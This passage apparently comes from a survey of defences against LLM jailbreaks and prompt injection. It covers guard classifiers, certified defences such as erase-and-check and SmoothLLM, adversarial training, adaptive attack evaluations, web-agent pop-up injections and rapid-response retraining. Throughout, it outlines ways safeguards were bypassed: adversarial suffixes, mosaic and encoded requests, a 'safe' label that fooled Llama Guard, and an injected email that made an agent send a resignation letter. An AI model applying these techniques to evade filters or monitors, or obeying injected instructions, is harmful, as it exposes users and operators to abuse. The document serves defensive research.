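Guard classifiers try to recognise harmful requests by their meaning, which would remove the need for a list of known strings. But they are usually language models too, so suffixes can work on them. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. According to Kolter, his team ran their search against it the same day and found a string that made it label a question about building a bomb as safe. The string seemed to work after any request.

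Meta could train the guard to recognise that string, but in 2023 Glukhov and colleagues gave several reasons to think that better training could never be enough.

One argument against filters comes from computability theory. A prompt can contain a program, or ask for one, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. A filter therefore can't classify all such prompts correctly. But this rules out only a perfect filter. A provider can still refuse any program that the filter can't check within a few seconds, and accept that it will refuse some harmless ones.

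They also point out that a user can ask for the answer in code. If the model replaces each letter with another according to a rule the user has supplied, the answer will be unintelligible to a filter that checks only the output. This assumes that the model can apply the code accurately and that the filter can't reverse it. A filter that also checks the user's instructions may be able to decode the answer, and a stricter one can block any text it can't decode. Blocking such text resembles Song and colleagues' advice to model normal traffic, and it has the same drawback as a perplexity filter, because people have legitimate reasons to send unusual text.

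The mosaic prompt, a term from Glukhov and colleagues, is the hardest case for a deployed filter. The user splits a forbidden task into questions that are each acceptable, asks them separately and combines the answers. Someone who wants to write malicious software might ask two ordinary programming questions in separate conversations, one about how to encrypt a folder and the other about how to make a program start automatically. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can stop this without refusing ordinary help, and the user can spread the questions over several accounts or companies. The user must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so the method helps novices least.

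In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, which applies when the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that recovering it takes a chosen amount of computation, whatever method the solver uses. Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a minute to solve. A model that can spend a minute on the prompt can recover the request and answer it, but a filter that has only one second can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

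The theorem assumes that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It shows that a model with this weakness can exist, not that every chatbot has it. A model would have to carry out the long calculation correctly and then comply with what it found, and a model trained to refuse might still refuse at that point. A second filter could also check the answer, although Ball and colleagues describe a setting in which filtering outputs is intractable as well.

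The assumption about computing power is realistic, because providers keep filters small so that checking a message takes far less computation than answering it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe by themselves. A provider could give the filter as much computation as the model, but that would roughly double the cost of handling each harmless question.

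## Certificates for language-model prompts, 2023–2026

Suffixes can fool filters as well as chatbots, so since 2023 several teams have tried to prove that a filter will still catch a harmful request if the attacker adds or changes only a limited number of tokens.

Certificates for images rely on changing an input by a small amount, which has no equivalent in text. A token's number is only its place in a vocabulary list, so tokens 500 and 501 need not be similar in meaning. The Gaussian noise used to certify images is therefore not well defined for prompts, as Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*.

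Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that earlier certificates for text mostly covered small edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, whereas someone jailbreaking a chatbot can add a suffix longer than the request itself. The newer certificates cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of tokens, whatever those tokens are.

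### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, puts a procedure around an ordinary safety filter. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat step 2 until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter labelled any of these versions harmful.

Suppose an attacker appends six tokens to a harmful request and d is 20. One of the shortened versions lacks exactly those six tokens, so it is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the six tokens were. For every suffix of at most d tokens,

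P(erase-and-check blocks request + suffix) ≥ P(filter flags the request alone).

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests, which a developer can measure without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, the list of 520 harmful requests that Zou's team had compiled. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, recognised 92% of them as harmful. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests held back for testing. Without the erasing procedure, 12-token suffixes optimised against the DistilBERT filter cut its detection rate to zero.

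A majority vote over the shortened prompts, as in randomized smoothing, can't certify suffixes longer than d/2 because too many of the shortened prompts would still contain part of the suffix. Erase-and-check instead labels a prompt harmful if any one version is classified as harmful. This rule works because an attacker gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so the certificate only has to cover harmful prompts being classified as harmless.

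The drawback is that a false alarm on any one check blocks a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the last word and the question mark turns "How do I build a bomb shelter?" into "How do I build a bomb". If a filter made independent mistakes on 1% of harmless texts, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts. In tests with d at 20, however, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was incomplete.

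That test was rather easy, however. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and the published examples are about subjects such as Marie Curie and Halloween, far from anything a filter should block.

### What the checks cost

Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version. A developer can cover suffixes of any length, since a 300-token input has only 300 possible beginnings, but each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm.

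The number of checks grows much faster if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. To cover three tokens inserted at any positions, the procedure must try removing every set of up to three tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, counting the inserted ones, that takes

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 checks.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Checks for a 100-token input |
|---|---|---|
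| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| At any separate positions | 3 | 166,751 |
| At any separate positions | 6 | About 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues' harmless test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, yet checking one with DistilBERT for up to four scattered adversarial tokens took 4.6 seconds on average, and checking for up to six took 28 seconds. With Llama 2, they tested no more than three scattered tokens. They knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, so the faster versions cover the automated suffix attacks that existed at the time.

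A variant of the method checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. Checking 30% of them caught more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. This variant has no certificate. The suffixes in the test were optimised against the filter alone, so an attacker who also took the random sampling into account might do better.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from an observation about the suffixes themselves. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters at random often reduced its success rate to below 1%. Their defence uses this fragility:

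1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically up to 20.
2. Change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Send every copy to the language model and judge whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers that agree with it.

The method resembles randomized smoothing, whose theorem for images holds for any classifier and any change within the radius. The guarantee from Robey and colleagues, however, depends on the assumption that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. Under this assumption, they can calculate the probability that at least k characters of the suffix change in a random copy, and from that the probability that the vote is safe. If each copy has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, a vote over ten copies is safe about 99.4% of the time.

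In tests of SmoothLLM, the suffixes from Zou's search succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with eight or more copies of each prompt, and reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9% with only two. On a second set of requests, a perplexity filter stopped these suffixes just as well with far less computation.

SmoothLLM's random edits also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. With 5% of characters changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 33.8% to 25.6% on a set of science questions. The science questions have four possible answers, so 25.6% is about what guessing would give, though Robey and colleagues describe the results on that test as close.

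### How the stability assumption held up

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any particular k. In one fitted curve for Llama 2, the rate is about 10% after ten changes and levels off at about 4%.

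Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the original certificate's assumption with a weaker one, that an attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε. A developer estimates ε by running known attacks, then calculates how many randomly edited copies of the prompt are needed. In their example, a company that wants a 95% chance of stopping suffix attacks on Llama 2 sets k to 6 and ε to 0.05, and needs about ten copies. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee depend on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who optimises suffixes to survive random edits can have a much higher ε, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt in this way.

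Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no gradient to follow, so they optimised suffixes against a smooth approximation of it. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. There is reason to distrust this result, because missing gradients had made many image defences look more robust than they were.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a stronger attack that uses no gradients. Instead, it tries token replacements and measures their effect on the whole defended system. Against SmoothLLM on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 62% to 68% of answers were still refusals, so roughly a third of the attacks succeeded. The test used only 50 requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which tends to overstate an attack's success rate. But Chen and colleagues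 think the true robustness is even lower, because SmoothLLM's randomness hampers the search. The same attack left defences without randomness, including a perplexity filter, with 0% to 2% robustness.

Fluent attacks often succeeded against SmoothLLM without being adapted to it. In PAIR, a second language model writes a readable jailbreak and revises it until the target complies. In Robey and colleagues' own tests, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. A readable request stays readable when one character in twenty is changed, so the model can often still follow it.

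### Certificates without an assumption about the attack

Chen and colleagues also derived certificates that hold for every attack within a limit, as the image theorem does. They certify a safety detector, because certifying a chatbot's own answers remains difficult in practice. In the simplest version, each token is hidden with probability β, and the detector judges many such partly hidden copies. Let p be the share it labels harmful. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are hidden in a fraction βᵈ of the copies, and those copies look exactly as they did before the attack. In the worst case, the attacker wins all the others, so the harmful share is still at least

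p − (1 − βᵈ).

Suppose each copy hides about 90% of the tokens (β = 0.9), the detector is right on every copy, and the system blocks a prompt when more than half the copies look harmful. If an attacker replaces six tokens, at least 53% of the copies will still look harmful. With seven, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, so the certificate stops at six. Certifying 20 replacements would require hiding nearly 97% of the tokens. A typical AdvBench request has 16 tokens, so on average only about half a token would remain visible.

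The certified limits are therefore small. Chen and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, which gives a certificate at least as good. They certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, with the attacker confined to a suffix area, the average was 6.41. The suffixes in Zou's original attack had 20 tokens. Model size doesn't limit this method, which needs only the detector's outputs, but every prompt requires many runs.

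Cheng and colleagues try to make the detector better at judging fragments. Their system keeps the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the operator's instructions, and shows the model a random selection of the user's tokens. They fine-tune Llama 3 to decide from these fragments whether to refuse. They report that this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts.

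Those results are measured, but the certificate itself requires too small a lead for the winning side. Let P₀ be the chance that a selection contains none of the attacker's tokens. The attacker could change the votes of all the remaining selections, so the lead must exceed 2 × (1 − P₀), but Cheng and colleagues require only 1 − 2P₀. If each selection shows 8 of 20 tokens, a single changed token appears in 40% of them and P₀ is 0.6. Any majority then meets their condition, even 55% to 45%, which the attacker might turn into 15% to 85%. They also call the certificate deterministic, but it relies on sampling and holds only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%.

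Both methods count replaced tokens, but a suffix makes the prompt longer. Chen and colleagues handle this by padding the prompt. Another approach certifies an edit distance, the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, by deleting tokens at random and taking a vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops this for text and other sequences, with a deletion rate that can vary between inputs. These certificates take a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to reduce it, using about 2,000 model runs per input as the baseline. Its own guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

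### Rephrased requests

None of these certificates covers a reworded request. Erase-and-check guarantees that adding tokens to "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" won't hide it from a filter that detects that sentence. But if the attacker asks for a scene in a thriller where a character explains the device, erasing tokens can't recover the original sentence. Certificates that cover two or six changed tokens don't apply either, because a paraphrase can change every word.

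Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself for future work. Their main argument for certificates is that new attacks keep defeating defences that lack them, while theirs holds against any added sequence up to the stated length. The theorem applies to any request the filter recognises, so if a developer trains the filter to recognise the thriller version, erase-and-check also covers that version with any short suffix added.

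This is an advantage over a blocklist, but the filter still has to recognise the request, which is harder. The 92% and 100% rates are for short, blunt requests from one collection, and DistilBERT had been trained on 400 others from the same collection. The rates are weak evidence of how often either filter would recognise a disguised request.

Robey and colleagues suggest replacing random character changes with paraphrases. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) does this by voting over several rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. A trained component chooses how to rewrite the prompt. In experiments on three models and three attacks, the method gave the best balance between robustness and ordinary performance among the defences compared. These results do not certify robustness. Proving such a guarantee would first require defining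 which prompts count as paraphrases of a harmful request.

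## Adversarial training of language models and its adaptive tests, 2022–2026

Adversarial training requires only a way to find inputs on which the model fails and someone to label them, so it can be used without a formal definition of which prompts count as attacks. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it to try to build a text filter that would almost never miss a failure, even one that an attacker had searched for.

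### Redwood's injury filter

The task was deliberately simple. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A smaller model, the filter, estimated the probability that the new sentence injured a character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the first model had to write another sentence. The filter's training had four stages:

1. Contractors labelled about 166,000 story excerpts, and the researchers trained the filter on them.
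2. Contractors tried to write excerpts that described an injury but scored below 5%. They produced 1,492.
3. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, which gave 12,514 more that the filter accepted.
4. Contractors edited injurious excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave another 4,904.

Contractors labelled every new excerpt, and the researchers retrained the filter after each stage. The average time a contractor needed to fool it rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the editing tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

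Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after it. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the first filter had already cut the rate of injurious sentences from 2.4% to 0.003%.

That reliability came mostly from a very strict threshold of about 0.2%, at which the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections mattered little because the story generator could try again, and readers rated the accepted sentences almost as highly as unfiltered ones. The same false positive rate would make a chatbot guard unusable, because a user's question can't be swapped for another one.

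In September 2022, four months after announcing the results, Redwood Research published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which it stated that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that the announcement had been too positive. One team member had needed only about 40 minutes with the editing tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass.

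The filter had also learned very little from the adversarial examples. At a 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted excerpts harmless, although contractors had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. Redwood thought the model was too small to learn much from a few thousand examples.

Some of the problem was how the team collected attacks. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the filter never trained on blatant ones. The researchers updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a few simple tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter recognising the style of these examples. Frequent retraining on small, fresh batches might have forced contractors to find new tricks, so Redwood did not consider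 the project proof that adversarial training can't work.

### Why searching for tokens is slow

A computer can generate new attacks without contractors, but the search takes much more computation for text than for images. PGD can change a pixel value slightly, whereas an attacker working with text can only swap one token for another. The effect of a whole swap is hard to estimate from the gradient, so the search has to try many swaps and run the model on each.

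Mądry's group computed seven gradients each time it attacked a CIFAR-10 image, whereas the suffix search by Zou and colleagues tested 256,000 candidates for one suffix. Liao and Sun took 122 hours to run that search separately for 100 requests. At that speed, attacking 10,000 training requests would take about 17 months. Most of the suffixes would be out of date before training could use them, because the model's weights would keep changing.

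Mazeika and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models, cut this cost by reusing unfinished attacks. Their training method is called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense:

1. Keep a pool of harmful requests, each with a suffix.
2. Pick a few and improve their suffixes with a few steps of token search against the current weights.
3. Update the weights so that the model becomes less likely to begin the harmful answer and more likely to refuse.
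4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, to keep the model useful.
5. Return the improved suffixes to the pool, and now and then replace some with new ones.

Each search continues from where it last stopped, so an update needs only a few search steps instead of 500. Mazeika and colleagues reported the best robustness at the time against the suffix search itself, but the model became somewhat worse at conversation, and its advantage was much smaller against readable attacks such as PAIR.

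### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding before it does anything else. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues used this to avoid the token search. For a harmful request with embeddings e, their objective resembles the one for images:

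min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, e + δ) ].

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is a limited change to the embeddings. L is large when the model is likely to give the harmful answer and small when it is likely to refuse. As in PGD training, a few gradient steps find a damaging δ before each weight update. Most of the altered embeddings don't match any token, so no user could type them. Researchers hope that a model that refuses throughout a region of embeddings also refuses at the few points there that correspond to real text.

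Xhonneux and colleagues' training made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more robust to suffix attacks and to the readable attacks AutoDAN and PAIR, although the models had seen no text attacks in training. One version of the method adds training on ordinary data to preserve usefulness, while another compares preferred with rejected answers and doesn't need such data. They reported that the models stayed useful with both versions.

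Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to a model's activations, the values that pass between its layers. Their method, latent adversarial training, searches for a small change to the activations that makes a chosen harmful answer likely, and trains the model to refuse despite that change. If jailbreaks with very different wording produce similar activations, training on one such change could replace training on many prompts. They reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks than R2D2 did, with orders of magnitude less computation and small losses on general tests.

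Circuit breakers, from a 2024 paper by Zou and other colleagues, don't search for attacks at all. The training data consists of harmful requests with harmful answers and a separate set of harmless conversations. For each harmful text, training compares the new model's activations with those of the original model and penalises any similarity:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations).

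On harmless text, training penalises any difference between the activations of the original model and those of the model being trained. The model therefore behaves normally until it starts to produce something harmful. At that point its activations no longer support a coherent answer, and it may produce nonsense. The designers reported that this method cut the success of unfamiliar attacks by nearly 90% on two open models and lowered scores on general tests by about 1% or less.

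All of these methods put the defence into the weights, so a trained model answers as quickly as before. But Xu and colleagues point out that developers must repeat the training for every new model, whereas they can reuse a separate filter across models.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and eleven other defences with attacks adapted to each. The defences belong to four families:

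- Prompting defences add text around the input. Spotlighting marks which parts the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, and RPO adds a passage tuned against earlier attacks.
- Training defences change the model's weights. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions inside untrusted data, while circuit breakers target harmful answers.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate detectors.
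- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted text. MELON runs an agent again with a different request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, because the untrusted text must have caused them.

Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

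- The gradient attack was the token search by Zou and colleagues, used only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target. Its own weights changed to favour whatever had scored well.
- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attempts, and another model rated them from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per target.
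- More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The researchers tested each defence against the automated attacks they thought most promising, and tested most of them against human attackers as well. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests, against StruQ in every case, and against RPO almost every time. The gradient attack succeeded against RPO on 96% of requests.

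Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, showed the clearest contrast between static and adaptive tests. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent uses tools such as email and calendars while an attacker hides instructions in the data. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Training still helped a little. The same search succeeded every time against ordinary Llama 3.3, with a median of 14 queries per success, compared with 37 against Meta SecAlign.

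The table shows defences that a developer can add to an existing model, tested on AgentDojo. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Added defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini | Tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
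| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many tasks. A test that used only the fixed attack would make both MELON and PIGuard look perfect on Gemini.

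A simple defence can get the same perfect score. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite every tool result to remove suspicious content before the agent saw it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack fell from 57.7% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. The researchers took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and proposed an attack that adapts to the defence.

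### How much help the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues set no practical limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day of computation on a cluster of processors can break it. The search attack against filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service would have no reason to show its users.

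The attacks relied only partly on these generous conditions. When the search attack succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker with an account on the same service could make that many attempts on their own agent before targeting someone else's. Hiding the feedback would slow this down, but attacks on Llama 3.3 beat MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know it was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew fully how it worked.

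On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Most human attempts failed, and some defences made failure more likely. In the MELON challenge, the defence cut the share of successful attempts against one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. An operator who can ban an attacker after a few failures might find that valuable. Spotlighting was much less consistent. It cut the share from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4, but the share rose on four of the other five models, including from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

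### Whether fresh attacks during training are enough

Nasr and colleagues say the training defences failed because a model trained on fixed or weak attacks doesn't learn to resist new ones. They draw on the history of image classifiers, where only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave lasting robustness, and only to the kind of attack it searched for.

This fits Meta SecAlign and StruQ well, but it fits circuit breakers less well, because they are trained mainly on harmful answers rather than a collection of jailbreaks. Evidently, a defence that doesn't depend on particular attacks can fail too. None of the twelve defences used R2D2, embedding perturbations or latent adversarial training, so the study provides little direct evidence about whether those methods would have resisted its attacks.

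Other results suggest that generating new attacks during training helps but is not enough. R2D2 searched for new suffixes throughout training, and it improved most against suffixes. Data Sentinel trained its detector against an attacker that adapted to it and reported almost no missed attacks, yet the reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case. That attack redefined the assigned task in ordinary language, so the model did what the attacker wanted while still appearing to follow its instructions. A detector cannot learn from this kind of prompt if the search used in training never produces it.

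Human testers also defeated latent adversarial training. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers spread their attacks over several messages. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences on which automated, single-message attacks had single-digit success rates. Latent adversarial training trains a model against small changes to its activations, and a long conversation may change them by more.

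Prompts have no agreed perturbation set, so each training method uses a substitute, such as 20-token suffixes or small changes to embeddings. Attackers can use other kinds of changes.

### Training on each new attack

Companies that run agents can keep adding new attacks to the training data. Google DeepMind described such a programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It continuously tests successive versions of Gemini with a set of adaptive attacks, typically designed to make the model send a user's private information to someone else. It then trains later versions on the attacks that succeed.

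OpenAI does much the same for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. In a December 2025 post, it described an attacking model that learns by trial and error to write prompt injections. The attacker can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work and uses them to improve the safeguards around it. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker may find some attacks before they do.

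OpenAI illustrated the benefit with an email that made an earlier agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The retrained agent noticed the attack and warned the user. This single example doesn't show how often the agent still fails. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which it doesn't expect anyone to eliminate.

The study by Nasr and colleagues is only a partly independent check, because its researchers included staff from both companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the model family that Google had hardened, followed AgentDojo's fixed injections 30% of the time. The search attack succeeded against it in every scenario, and the median success took 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the median success took 58 queries. Even without an added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted more search attacks than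 Gemini did with any defence in the table except PIGuard. This suggests that a developer's own training can matter more than defences a customer adds afterwards, but the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

These tests predate OpenAI's post and show only how two models performed in 2025. Continuous training may still be worthwhile if the company finds attacks faster than criminals do. The Go program KataGo shows the limit of this approach. After nine rounds of training, each against the latest adversary, it beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to the next one.

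### Detectors and web agents in 2026

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal values. One of them, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the activations point in a direction associated with refusals. The researchers changed the usual suffix search to minimise

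(1 − λ) × jailbreak loss + λ × detection loss,

where the first loss is small when the model begins to comply and the second when the detector sees nothing unusual. A λ of only 0.05 or 0.1 was enough. Averaged over the four detectors, 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of those on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. Carlini and Wagner had fooled image detectors in nearly the same way in 2017.

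The researchers' own detector compares a prompt with a set of reference prompts at every layer. It sorts the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and drift towards harmless ones across the layers, which gives them an unusual sequence of ranks. An attack adapted to this detector succeeded undetected only 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna.

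Those figures may well rise. Ranks change in whole-number steps, so they have no useful gradient, and the attack had to optimise distances instead. A better substitute for ranks could make the attack stronger, as happened with several image defences. Both models also date from 2023.

The same team measured false positives on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge each prompt, wrongly flagged 55% of these harmless prompts. Training detectors on more prompts of this kind reduced false positives but often let more attacks through. For a detector called SaP, this training lowered false positives from 3% to 1% but also lowered the share of ordinary suffix attacks it caught from 73% to 41%.

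Agents that browse the web face a similar trade-off. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up showed an ordinary request, such as to sign in again after a session had expired, but its button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download. The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and could revise a page for up to ten rounds.

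The researchers tested two agents built on the same small open model, one that used only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. Without a defence, the fixed pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time. Most defences barely changed this, so adapting the attack could add little. The largest differences were for the few defences that had seemed to work:

| Defence and agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
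|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, agent with page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, agent with page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was. It did well at first because the fixed pages happened to look too plain, but an attacker could evade the check by changing the background. DeAction, which checks whether each action serves the user's task, resisted attacks best for the agent with page elements, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

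WARD, a detector its designers had hardened against adaptive text attacks, let through nearly all the fixed pop-ups. The researchers then trained its larger version on those pop-ups, and the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero for both agents. But the false positive rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the agent that used only screenshots and to 76.7% for the other. On harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark, it rose from zero to more than 40%, so the detector had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers measured the zero attack success rate on the fixed pages, not on new ones adapted to the retrained detector.

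## Classifiers retrained on each new jailbreak, 2024–2026

Retraining the detector WARD on new pop-ups stopped those pop-ups but also made it block many harmless ones. A company that updates a chatbot's guard classifier after each new jailbreak similarly risks blocking harmless requests. The updates are still attractive because they don't require changing the model that the guard protects.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making such updates a defence in their own right. A company would watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family after seeing one or a few examples. Peng and colleagues chose this over seeking a system that resists every attack because attackers had broken some of the best defences within hours of their release.

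### Rapid response

The strongest version of their method works as follows:

1. Find a jailbreak that has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example through a slow human review, but not in time to stop it.
2. Ask a language model to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and write similar prompts for other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the guard on the original jailbreak, the new variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
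4. Adjust the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies. They also made an altered version of each to imitate attackers who change a jailbreak after a company blocks it.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model revises a prompt until it succeeds | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
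| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
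| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

The many-shot attack failed every time at first because the guard, Meta's Llama Guard 2, detected the harmful examples. The researchers then added a note to each message describing the message as safe, and the guard no longer blocked the attack.

They compared retraining the guard with four other ways to use the variants. Two were blocking text patterns written by a language model and training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The other two were showing the guard the five most similar known attacks with every new prompt and appending a reminder of the model's principles to the user's message.

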